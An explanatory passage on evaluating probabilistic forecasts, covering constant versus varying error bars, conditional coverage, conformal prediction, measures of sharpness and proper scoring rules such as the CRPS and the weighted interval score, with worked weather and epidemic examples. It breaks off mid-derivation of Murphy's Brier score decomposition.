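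The constant error bar is still of some use to the grower. When the central forecast rises to 7 °C, the probability of frost falls to about 0.5%, and she doesn't need to protect the trees. A fixed error bar around a changing forecast is therefore much better than a climatological forecast. But she can't use it to tell on which days a forecast of 3 °C is safe.

The two forecasters' CRPS values differ much less than the grower's costs do. A formula from Gneiting and colleagues implies that the expected CRPS of an auto-calibrated forecast is half the average distance between two independent draws from it. For N(0, σ²) this is σ/√π, or 0.564 on calm days and 1.693 on volatile days, with an average of 1.128. Two draws from the constant distribution both come from its calm half a quarter of the time, both from its volatile half another quarter, and one from each the rest of the time. The differences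 between the draws have variances of 2, 18 and 10 respectively, which gives an expected CRPS of 1.195. The constant error bar therefore raises the expected score by 0.067 on either kind of day, an increase of 12% on calm days but only 4% on volatile ones.

The varying error bar improves the CRPS by just 5.6% but cuts the grower's costs by almost half. Richardson's interpretation of the CRPS in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* explains the gap. An improvement in CRPS measures the average gain in value over all cost-loss ratios and all thresholds. Many users in that average care about events near the centre of the forecast, such as a minimum below 3 °C in this example, which has a probability of 50% whatever the spread. The gains go mainly to users with low cost-loss ratios who worry about unusual outcomes, and most of the real users on Richardson's list have low ratios.

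Real forecast errors often behave like those in the example. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. One method used a standard time-series model with a normal distribution, whose spread changed only slowly as its 40-day training period moved forward, so it did not account for quick changes in predictability. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, and its PIT values were correlated for up to five hours. Gneiting and colleagues took the correlation as a sign that the spread of the errors was changing.

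If the temperature forecaster had attached a normal distribution with her overall variance of 5 to every forecast, her 90% intervals would have covered 89% of outcomes, but her 50% intervals would have covered 63%. When the true spread varies, a constant normal distribution has too little probability near the centre and in the tails, so its coverage can be nearly right at one level and wrong at another.

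Economists have found the same problem with constant error bars around the average forecasts in surveys. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2018), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, used past forecast errors to estimate the uncertainty of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their model lets the error variance change over time, and it measured uncertainty more accurately than methods that assume a constant variance.

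### Coverage on average and coverage case by case

The constant 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time on average, which statisticians call marginal or unconditional coverage. It lacks conditional coverage, which would require it to contain the outcome 90% of the time on calm days and on volatile days alike, and in any other circumstances that the forecaster can identify. Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, but the converse is false.

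Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticized most researchers for assuming that errors had constant variance even when the data clearly contradicted this, and for then testing only average coverage. He proposed tests of conditional coverage instead and applied them to exchange-rate forecasts used in risk management. A common version checks whether hits and misses come in random order. If volatile days come in runs, as they often do in financial markets, a constant error bar's misses also come in runs, and the test exposes the problem. The test does not detect the problem in the temperature example because the kinds of day occur in random order, so the evaluator has to sort the days by kind before counting hits and misses.

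Conformal prediction raises the same problem. The simplest conformal method finds roughly the 90th percentile of a model's absolute errors on unseen data, then extends an interval by that distance on both sides of every new forecast. Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, explain that such methods guarantee average coverage for any model and any distribution of the data, if the old and new cases are exchangeable (their order carries no information). The guarantee does not cover individual cases. In the temperature example, this method would give the constant interval of 7.69 °C.

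*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, a 2019 paper, shows that no method can usefully guarantee case-by-case coverage without assumptions about the data. The paper also considers a weaker guarantee, that the intervals have 90% coverage in every group of cases that makes up at least a share δ of the total. This is easy to achieve with intervals that miss at most 0.1 × δ of all outcomes, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the group's miss rate is at most 10%. The paper proves that, without such assumptions, no method can achieve this weaker guarantee with substantially shorter intervals.

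In the temperature example, volatile days make up half of the total, so constant 95% intervals are an easy way to guarantee at least 90% coverage on those days. These intervals are 9.87 °C wide every day, as wide as the varying forecaster's intervals on volatile days. On average, they are 50% wider than the intervals of the varying forecaster, who knows what kind of day it is.

The result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible group and every possible distribution, so it does not force forecasters to accept this drawback in every case. If a forecaster knows in advance which groups matter and can tell which group a case belongs to, she can calibrate for those groups. Xie and colleagues cite a conformal procedure by Gibbs and others that provides such a guarantee. They also describe their own method, which aims for roughly correct coverage in all circumstances without guaranteeing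 it.

### Measures that hide the difference

The varying error bar is sharper at the 90% level, as one would expect because it uses more information, but other measures of sharpness can give a different result.

| Measure | Constant error bar | Varying error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of 50% intervals | 2.16 °C | 2.70 °C |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 7.69 °C | 6.58 °C |
| Average standard deviation | 2.24 °C | 2.00 °C |
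| Average variance | 5 | 5 |

Gneiting and colleagues proved that if a forecaster always issues the same distribution and is probabilistically calibrated, that distribution's variance is at least the average of the true variances. The two are equal only if the true distributions all have the same mean, because the variance of the long-run distribution is the average variance within cases plus the variance of the means between cases. In the 2007 simulation the means varied, which made the climatological forecaster's variance twice the ideal forecaster's. In the temperature example, the errors have a mean of zero on both kinds of day, so the between-case part is zero and both forecasters have an average variance of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Comparing average variances can therefore detect missing information about the centre of the distribution, but not about its spread.

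The result at the 50% level is odder, because the less informed forecaster looks sharper. Her constant interval extends 1.08 °C either side of the central forecast. It contains the outcome on 72% of calm days and 28% of volatile days, which averages 50%. Outcomes on calm days cluster near the centre, so a narrow interval captures many of them. On volatile days, the forecaster with the varying error bar needs an interval 4.05 °C wide to capture half of the outcomes, while her rival uses a narrower one and misses most of them. The constant interval is shorter on average than the varying one at every level below about 80%. Above that level, it is longer on average because it must be wide enough to capture more of the extreme outcomes on volatile days, which makes it wider than needed on calm ones.

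An interval forecaster who cared only about average width could go further. *Prediction intervals with controlled length in the heteroscedastic Gaussian regression* (2022) gives the rule for the shortest intervals with a given average coverage. The forecaster picks one threshold for all cases and includes every outcome whose probability density is above it. For 50% coverage in the temperature example, the interval is 2.98 °C wide on calm days and 1.03 °C wide on volatile days, so it is narrower when she knows less. The average width is 2.00 °C, and coverage is 86% on calm days and 14% on volatile days. At the 90% level, the shortest intervals cover 96% of calm days and 84% of volatile ones. Their average width is 6.27 °C, compared with 6.58 °C for intervals with 90% coverage on both kinds of day.

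This is a problem for a common way of ranking interval forecasts, which prefers the shorter of two intervals if each interval's hits are independent of one another and have the right frequency. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) justifies this rule on the grounds that the shorter interval presumably rests on better information. But in the temperature example both 50% intervals meet the conditions, and the rule selects the constant one, which rests on worse information. The paper also shows how hard it is to rank intervals whose coverage is wrong, and recommends that forecasters issue whole distributions instead, because evaluators can compare these with proper scores. The CRPS, one such score, ranks the two temperature forecasters correctly.

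However, intervals that vary in width are not necessarily more useful. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who predict patients' recovery times. From past records, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both doctors' intervals have 60% coverage, and Bob's are shorter on average, at 3.75 years against 4. But Bob's intervals vary for no medical reason, so a patient who asked him twice might get two different answers.

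Min and colleagues tested the same trick on a conformal method with simulated data. To reach a target coverage of 80%, they gave a random 4% of cases an interval of zero width and the other 96% an interval with a target coverage of 83.3%. The average width fell from 21.9 to 21.3 with no loss of average coverage. The errors in this simulation clustered around two distant values, so the intervals already had to span the gap, and raising their coverage slightly barely widened them. To detect such tricks, Min and colleagues propose measuring how much the interval for the same case changes between runs of the method. The temperature forecaster's error bar would pass this test, since it varies only with the kind of day.

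### When a constant uncertainty is right

A constant error bar is correct if the spread of the errors doesn't vary. The ideal forecaster in the 2007 simulation always issued a distribution with variance 1, because that was the true variance whatever μ was. Varying the spread would have made her forecasts worse.

A constant uncertainty is also correct if the spread varies but nothing known beforehand predicts it. If nobody can tell a calm day from a volatile one until it is over, the mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) is the true distribution given what anyone knows, and its 90% interval, 7.69 °C wide, is correct. Similarly, a forecast distribution that never changes is right if nothing predicts the outcome. Pohle cites the economists Clements and Hendry, who call a variable unpredictable from a set of information if its distribution given that information is the same as its long-run distribution.

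Most cases lie in between, because forecasters have clues that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the temperature forecaster has a signal that identifies the kind of day correctly with some probability. She can trust it completely and issue N(0, 1) or N(0, 9) for the error, or she can allow for its mistakes by issuing a mixture of the two. If the signal is right 80% of the time, she responds to "calm" with a mixture of 80% N(0, 1) and 20% N(0, 9). The table gives her expected CRPS, which is 1.195 if she ignores the signal.

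| Signal is right | Taken at face value | Allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| 80% | 1.182 | 1.171 |
| 70% | 1.208 | 1.184 |
| 50% | 1.262 | 1.195 |

If she treats the signal as always right, it has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the constant error bar. If she allows for its mistakes, the signal never makes her forecasts worse on average, but the gain shrinks quickly as the signal gets less reliable. A signal that is right 80% of the time gives only 36% of the gain from a perfect one.

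Pohle gives a similar example for the centre of the distribution. A forecaster sees μ from the 2007 simulation with random noise added, and treats the noisy value as exact. Her central forecast has a larger squared error than the climatological forecaster's once the variance of the noise exceeds 1, and her log score is worse once it exceeds 0.69. If she shrinks the noisy value towards zero and widens her distribution to match, she does better than the climatological forecaster however large the noise. So a constant forecast can be the safer choice for someone who has poor information and cannot find out how poor it is.

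Long-range forecasts also tend towards a constant. If each value of a series is 0.8 times the last one plus a random error, the best forecast explains 64% of the variance one step ahead, 11% five steps ahead and 1% ten steps ahead. In Pohle's evaluation of the Bank of England's inflation and growth forecasts, most of the forecast quantiles had considerable resolution at short horizons. Resolution fell gradually towards zero at longer horizons, and beyond that point miscalibration often rose. At those horizons a forecaster would have lost little by issuing the long-run distribution every quarter.

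## How is sharpness measured?

Evaluators usually measure sharpness by the average width of the prediction intervals. Some use the standard deviation or entropy of the predictive distributions instead. For yes-or-no events, evaluators measure how much the stated probabilities vary. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders because they depend on different features of a forecast.

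### Average interval width

One measure of sharpness is the average width of the central 90% interval across all cases, where the width is the forecast's 95th percentile minus its 5th percentile. Computing it requires no outcomes. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) uses this measure for electricity prices, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* uses it for weather. One interval level is rarely enough, because a forecast can be narrow in the middle and still have long tails. Gneiting and colleagues report both 50% and 90% intervals.

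The width of a prediction interval has the same units as the outcome, so the operator of a wind farm knows what an average width of 5 m/s means. But widths in different units can't show whether that wind forecast is sharper than a temperature forecast with a width of 6 °C. Even for a single quantity, a change of scale can reverse a comparison. A rainfall interval from 1 to 3 mm is half as wide as one from 10 to 14 mm, but about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

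*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that several projects collecting COVID-19 forecasts have used. If the forecasts come as quantiles, the program combines several levels into one number, a weighted average of the interval widths. If they come as random samples, it reports a rescaled median absolute deviation, which is based on the median distance of the samples from their own median. For a symmetric forecast, that distance is half the width of the 50% interval, so it has the same weakness. In the temperature example of the previous section, it would rate the constant error bar as sharper than the better-informed varying one.

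### The Stateline wind forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues showed how to use widths in practice with their study of the Stateline wind farm. They compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of hourly average wind speed, made from May to November 2003:

- The persistence method takes the latest wind speed as its central forecast. It applies the 19 most recent errors of this rule to that value, and the 19 results form the predictive distribution.
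- The autoregressive method is the standard time-series model from the previous section.
- The regime-switching space-time (RST) method also uses measurements from two nearby weather towers. It works out which of several wind regimes prevails and has a separate model for each.

| Method | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Width of 50% / 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% / 89.2% | 2.63 / 7.51 | 1.20 |
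| Autoregressive | 55.6% / 90.4% | 2.74 / 6.55 | 1.12 |
| RST | 51.2% / 88.4% | 2.20 / 5.31 | 0.97 |

Coverage of the 90% intervals is within 2 percentage points of the target for every method, so it hardly separates the methods, but interval width does. RST's 90% intervals are 19% narrower than those of the autoregressive method and 29% narrower than those of persistence. RST also has the lowest CRPS, and it beat the autoregressive method in each of the seven months. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of that would be only 1/128.

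Which of the other two methods is sharper depends on the interval level. Persistence has wider 90% intervals than the autoregressive method but narrower 50% intervals. The autoregressive method has the better CRPS, which takes the whole distribution into account.

### Comparing widths fairly

Prediction intervals may be narrow because the forecaster knows a lot or because she understates her uncertainty, like the forecaster who halved her standard deviation. In the second case, the intervals contain the outcome less often than their stated probability. Widths are therefore comparable only between forecasters who are about equally well calibrated.

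Small differences in coverage affect the comparison of interval widths at Stateline. If the errors are roughly normal, one percentage point of coverage near the 90% level corresponds to about 3% of the interval's width. Adjusting each method's intervals to contain exactly 90% of outcomes would give widths of about 7.7 m/s for persistence, 6.5 m/s for the autoregressive method and 5.6 m/s for RST. RST's intervals would then be about 14% narrower than the autoregressive method's, rather than 19%, so differences in coverage don't explain most of its advantage.

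At the 50% level, the same adjustment changes the ranking. The autoregressive intervals contain 55.6% of outcomes, so they are wider than they need to be. Intervals with the correct coverage would be about 2.4 m/s wide, compared with 2.6 m/s for persistence. The autoregressive method then ranks second at both levels, as it does under the CRPS.

Such adjustments are only possible if the evaluator reports coverage and width together. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) claims narrower intervals for weather forecasts and lists the change in coverage beside the change in width.

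Equal coverage is still weak evidence of comparable calibration. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that the usual check measures only average coverage over all cases. The constant error bar passed that check, although its coverage was wrong on both calm and volatile days. An evaluator who finds a difference in width should therefore also compare coverage within groups of cases, such as seasons or ranges of interval width.

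### Sharpness diagrams

An average width does not show how much the intervals vary in width. This hardly mattered in the 2007 simulation, because every forecaster except Hamill's always issued intervals of the same width. In practice, a good forecaster's intervals usually vary. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend a box plot of the widths for each method, an idea they took from a 2004 paper by John Bremnes. They call the result a sharpness diagram. Each box plot marks the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

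At Stateline, the interval widths varied most for persistence, less for RST and least for the autoregressive method. How the methods are built explains much of this. The autoregressive spread changes only slowly, while RST can react as soon as the wind regime changes. The persistence method's 90% interval runs from the smallest to the largest of its 19 values, because a new value should fall between these extremes in 18 cases out of 20. Its width therefore depends on the two most extreme recent errors, so a single sudden gust can widen the interval for the next 19 hours.

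The box plots show how much the interval widths vary, which the averages hide, but more variation does not in itself make a forecast better. Persistence had the most variable intervals and the worst CRPS. The doctor in the previous section who gave out zero-width intervals at random would also produce a long box. The evaluator needs the outcomes to find out whether the wide intervals came at the right times.

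*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, measures sharpness with a single number, the average standard deviation that a model predicts. It separately reports "dispersion", which is how much this predicted uncertainty varies from case to case. Two models with the same average sharpness can differ greatly in dispersion.

### Sharpness curves

An evaluator can also plot the average interval width at every level from 0 to 100%, instead of choosing two levels. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) show in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* that very different forecasts can have the same curve. This happens with two normal distributions that have the same variance but different centres, because moving a distribution does not change its widths. They also construct two distributions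 with the same median and the same curve that divide their uncertainty differently between the two sides of the median.

Two forecasts with different shapes can have central prediction intervals of the same width at every level. Suppose two forecasters predict how many centimetres a river will rise by tomorrow. One issues an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 cm, which has a long upper tail and gives no probability to a fall. The other issues a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped, with the same median of 6.9 cm and a scale of 5 cm. For both, the interval that leaves out a probability of β/2 at each end is 10 × ln((1 − β/2)/(β/2)) cm wide.

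| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval (cm) | 2.9 to 13.9 | 1.4 to 12.4 |
| 90% interval (cm) | 0.5 to 30.0 | −7.8 to 21.7 |
| Width of 50% / 90% interval (cm) | 11.0 / 29.4 | 11.0 / 29.4 |
| Standard deviation (cm) | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Probability of a rise above 25 cm | 8.2% | 2.6% |

If the river floods after a rise of 25 cm, the first forecast gives three times the flood risk of the second. The curve shows how much uncertainty there is but not which side of the median it lies on. Milanesi and colleagues therefore combine the average interval width with the average distance by which outcomes miss the interval, the two quantities that make up the interval score.

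### Standard deviation, variance and entropy

The standard deviation summarises the whole distribution in the units of the outcome and needs no choice of level. The standard deviation and its square, the variance, both give a lot of weight to the tails and depend on how far apart the possible outcomes are. Averaging variances can also hide differences between forecasters, as in the tie between the constant and the varying error bar.

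Entropy depends only on the probabilities. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over outcomes with probabilities p, measured in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, Syrjänen (2025) compares entropy and variance and proposes the measure in the last column of this table.

| Probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Gini-based measure |
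|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24, 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.16, 0, 0, 0.84 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.27, 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

The first two forecasts have the same variance, though the first is nearly uniform and the second puts 84% probability on one outcome. The second forecast's variance is raised by the remaining 16%, which lies at the far end of the scale. This is appropriate if the numbers are storms in a month, since predicting 3 when the answer is 0 is a bad miss. But if they are codes for four election candidates, the distances between them are meaningless and variance is the wrong measure.

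For continuous quantities, entropy also depends on the units. The entropy of a normal distribution is 1.42 + ln σ in natural units, so changing from metres per second to kilometres per hour adds ln 3.6, or 1.28, to the entropy of every forecast. The ranking of the forecasts stays the same, but the values are hard to interpret because they have no natural zero and are negative for very narrow distributions.

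An auto-calibrated forecaster who gains information should not look less sharp on average. Variance, standard deviation and entropy always meet this requirement, which is one advantage they have over interval widths. According to Syrjänen, Jordan showed in 2026 that the width of central intervals can violate the requirement, as happened with the 50% intervals in the temperature example. The average entropy in that example is 2.15 for the constant error bar and 1.97 for the varying one.

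### A measure based on the Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally people share income. Syrjänen applies it to the way a forecast shares out probability. The more unequal the probabilities, the sharper the forecast. For n possible outcomes, the calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the probabilities from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the j-th probability by (2j − n − 1)/(n − 1). For four outcomes, the weights are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.
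3. Add up the results.

The Gini-based measure of sharpness is 0 if all n outcomes are equally likely and 1 if one is certain. If the forecaster rules out some outcomes and treats the rest as equally likely, the score is the number ruled out divided by n − 1, so the forecast 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 scores 2/3. By entropy, this forecast is sharper than 0, 0.05, 0.27, 0.68, because entropy is very sensitive to the 0.05 probability given to an outcome that the first forecast rules out. The second forecast is sharper by the Gini-based measure because it gives its most likely outcome a higher probability.

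To apply the Gini-based measure to a continuous quantity, the forecaster first has to choose a bounded range of possible values. A forecast spread evenly over a tenth of that range scores 0.9. The measure also works for several quantities at once, where there is no single interval width. Meteorologists often use determinant sharpness in that case, a generalisation of the standard deviation that takes account of correlations. Syrjänen compared two forecasts of wind speed and direction, each made 120 hours ahead, that had about the same determinant sharpness but Gini-based scores of 0.81 and 0.94. With the range used in that study, these scores correspond to even spreads over squares about 23 and 13 m/s across.

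The score depends on the chosen range. Suppose a forecaster narrows her forecast of each of the two wind components from an interval 4 m/s wide to one 2 m/s wide. Her score rises from 0.84 to 0.96 on a range of 10 by 10 m/s, but only from 0.9936 to 0.9984 on a range of 50 by 50 m/s. Syrjänen gives formulas for converting scores between ranges, so the choice doesn't change the ranking, but a score is hard to interpret without its range. Distributions without limits, such as the normal, have to be cut off first, for instance at a range that contains 99% of the probability of every forecast.

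For a symmetric forecast with a single peak, the measure equals 1 − 4d/L, where d is the expected distance of the outcome from the centre under the forecast and L is the length of the range, so it adds nothing to a simple measure of spread. On average, a better-informed auto-calibrated forecaster never scores worse than a less-informed one, but she may score no better. In the temperature example with a range of 40 °C, both error bars score 0.84. Syrjänen presents the measure as a supplement to variance and entropy, and it is most useful for forecasts with several peaks or several quantities.

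### Probabilities of yes-or-no events

Forecasts of yes-or-no events have no intervals to measure, and the closeness of their probabilities to 0 or 1 is a poor guide to how much the forecaster knows. If an event happens on 1% of days, a forecaster who knows only that rate can say "1%" every day. Evaluators therefore often measure how much the stated probabilities vary, usually by their standard deviation, which is 0 for rain forecaster A and 0.35 for B.

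*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) relates this kind of sharpness to the information in the forecasts and notes that more informative forecasts are harder to calibrate. A has to get only one frequency right, while B has to get two.

If an event happens with frequency o, the standard deviation of a calibrated forecaster's probabilities cannot exceed √(o(1 − o)), the standard deviation of the outcomes coded as 1 and 0. A forecaster reaches this limit only by always forecasting 0% or 100% and always being right. The limit is 0.46 for an event that happens on 30% of days but 0.10 for one that happens on 1% of days, so raw standard deviations make forecasters of rare events look vague.

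Normalised sharpness removes this effect by dividing the forecaster's standard deviation by the limit. B's is 0.35/0.46, or 76%. For a calibrated forecaster, the square of normalised sharpness is the share of the variance in the outcomes that the forecasts explain. B's forecasts explain 57% of the variance, and they brought users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios the same share of the possible saving. A miscalibrated forecaster can exceed 100%. For an event with a frequency of 10%, someone who forecasts 0% and 100% on alternate days has a normalised sharpness of 167%.

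Hess (2025) used the measure in *Radar Maxima* to evaluate a new heavy-rain forecast product at the German weather service. The product statistically corrects a 20-member ensemble of weather model runs, using training data from 2010 to 2023. It predicts the chance of heavy rain somewhere within 40 km of a station, as seen by radar, while the raw ensemble predicts rain at the station itself. For rain above 5 mm an hour at 399 stations in 2024, the new product's normalised sharpness fell from 80% to 60% as the forecasts reached further ahead, while the raw ensemble's fell from just under 60% to between 30% and 40%. The unadjusted sharpness of forecasts issued at midnight rose again in the afternoon because of the daily cycle of showers. Dividing by the variability of the outcomes removed this effect.

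These percentages reflect the size of the forecast area as well as the statistical correction, because rain somewhere in a large area is easier to predict than rain at one point. Hess found it difficult to separate the two effects. Both products also overestimated the chance of heavy rain whenever they put it above 5%, and the raw ensemble did so more strongly. Part of the variation in the raw ensemble's probabilities was therefore unjustified, so its figure of 30% to 40% overstates how much it could tell users about the rain.

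## How can one score reward calibration and sharpness together?

An evaluator who reports coverage and interval width separately still has to choose between a sharper forecaster and a better calibrated one. A scoring rule settles this by turning each forecast and its outcome into a single penalty. The evaluator averages the penalties over many cases and ranks the forecaster with the lowest average first. She has to choose the rule carefully, because some rules encourage forecasters to misstate what they believe.

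### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. Her penalty is the distance between her stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest when she says 0%, so the formula rewards her for giving a sharper forecast than she believes.

If the penalty is the squared distance instead, she expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which equals (p − 0.3)² + 0.21. This is lowest when she says 30%.

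A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution of the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster raises her expected penalty if she overstates or understates her uncertainty.

Forecasting competitions have sometimes used improper rules. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) discusses FluSight, the flu forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight used a score that also gave credit for probability in categories near the outcome. Suppose there are three categories with true probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and credit extends to neighbouring categories. A forecaster who gives 100% to the middle category gets full credit whatever happens.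 A forecaster who states the true probabilities gets only 75% credit when the outcome falls in either outer category, which happens half of the time.

### Four common scores

| Score | Forecast | Penalty for outcome y |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | probability p of an event | (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not |
| Log score | probabilities, or a density f | −ln of the probability given to y, or −ln f(y) |
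| CRPS | distribution F | ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x ≥ y and 0 if not |
| Interval score | central interval from l to u that leaves out a probability α | (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which y misses the interval |

For each x, the forecaster gives probability F(x) to the event that the outcome is x or less, and the CRPS is the Brier score for that event, integrated over all x. It also equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from F, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from F. If F is a point forecast, all draws are the same, so the CRPS is the absolute error.

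The table below applies the scores to the temperature forecaster from the first section, who issued a normal distribution centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Her 90% interval ran from 16.7 to 23.3 °C.

| Outcome | Absolute error of a point forecast of 20 °C | CRPS | Log score | Interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 6.6 |
| 22 °C | 2 | 1.20 | 2.11 | 6.6 |
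| 26 °C | 6 | 4.87 | 6.11 | 60.8 |

Even when her central forecast is exactly right, she receives a CRPS penalty of 0.47 because she was uncertain. When it is wrong, her penalty is smaller than the point forecaster's because she allowed for error.

The interval score is a penalty equal to the width of the interval plus, when the outcome falls outside it, 2/α times the distance by which it misses. The factor 2/α makes the score proper. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each degree outside the interval adds 20 points. If the forecaster raises the upper end by a small amount, the width penalty grows by that amount every time, but the penalty for a miss shrinks by 20 times as much whenever the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore reduces her average penalty as long as more than 5% of outcomes lie above it, and lowering it does so if fewer do. The same holds at the lower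 end, so the best interval leaves out 5% of outcomes on each side.

If the forecaster halves her stated standard deviation to 1 °C while her errors keep a standard deviation of 2 °C, her interval narrows from 6.6 to 3.3 °C. Her expected interval score rises from 8.3 to 12.5, because the penalties for misses grow by more than the width shrinks.

### The weighted interval score

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC used. Each team reported a median and 11 central intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. The log score needs a whole distribution, so Bracher and colleagues proposed the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the intervals into one number. For K intervals that leave out probabilities α₁ to α_K, the evaluator does the following:

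1. Take half the absolute error of the median.
2. Add the interval score of each interval, multiplied by half of its α.
3. Divide the total by K + ½.

With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

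Each interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls below or above it, so the weighted interval score (WIS) splits into three parts: spread, overprediction and underprediction. Suppose a forecaster predicts next week's deaths with a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 90% interval from 50 to 150, and 160 people die.

| Part of the forecast | Weight | Width | Penalty for underprediction |
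|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1/2 | 0 | 60 |
| 50% interval | 1/4 | 40 | 4 × 40 = 160 |
| 90% interval | 1/20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Weighted sum, divided by 2.5 | | 6 | 32 |

The WIS is 38 deaths, of which 6 come from the spread and 32 from underprediction. A point forecast of 100 would have scored 60.

Bracher and colleagues split the weighted interval score (WIS) into interval width and penalties for misses to compare two models' one-week-ahead forecasts in the 2016/17 flu season. The KCDE model had a WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the SARIMA model 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, so SARIMA's worse score came from larger penalties for misses. Both models' 80% intervals were too wide. SARIMA's contained 88% of outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them.

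A larger comparison comes from a 2022 challenge on severe West Nile virus disease, which Harp, Holcomb and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA*. Eight teams forecast the year's cases in each county of the contiguous United States. Underprediction made up 53% of the WIS on average, spread 36% and overprediction 11%. The best forecast was an ensemble that took the median of the submitted forecasts, with a score of 0.058. A simple distribution fitted to each county's past case counts scored 0.059. (Harp and colleagues took logarithms of all counts first, because otherwise the counties with the most cases tend to have the highest scores.)

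The 53% doesn't prove that the teams' forecasts were biased. Bosse and colleagues point out that a calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of overprediction and underprediction. In most counties the median forecast was zero, which can't be too high because case counts can't be negative. Harp and colleagues also report that the ensemble's medians added up to 425 cases, while 826 occurred, but the medians of many counties will usually add up to less than the expected total because case counts have long upper tails.

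### Cooke's criticism

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on expert judgment, objected to the interval score in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022). He considered an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table gives the expected interval score of several forecasts.

| Interval | Stated level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
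| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 |
| the single point 0.5 | 40% | 0.83 |
| the single point 0.5 | 90% | 5.00 |

Cooke makes three points with these figures. The two 90% intervals get different scores, even though they are equally wide and contain the outcome equally often. An expert who is allowed to choose the level can lower the expected score just by choosing a small one. An expert who falsely claims a 40% chance of hitting a single point scores better than one who gives a correct 90% interval.

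The last two comparisons are between intervals with different levels, which the interval score is not meant to compare. At the 40% level, the correct interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has an expected score of 0.70, which beats the single point's 0.83. Cooke concedes that a fixed 90% level rules out the single-point example, and the forecast hubs do fix the levels. The two 90% intervals do score differently, but the score is designed for central intervals, whose ends at this level are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the interval from 0.1 to 1 gets both wrong. Bracher and colleagues left out other kinds of interval because evaluating them is conceptually difficult.

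Cooke's broader objection applies to every score averaged over cases. Suppose an expert gives a probability of ½ for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Each toss gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the average is the same for 50 heads as for 100, even though 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin. An evaluator can still recover this difference by splitting the score into parts.

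### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split in 1973. Group the cases by stated probability. Let wₖ be the share of cases in group k, pₖ the stated probability, qₖ the frequency of the event in the group and o the overall frequency. The derivation has three steps:

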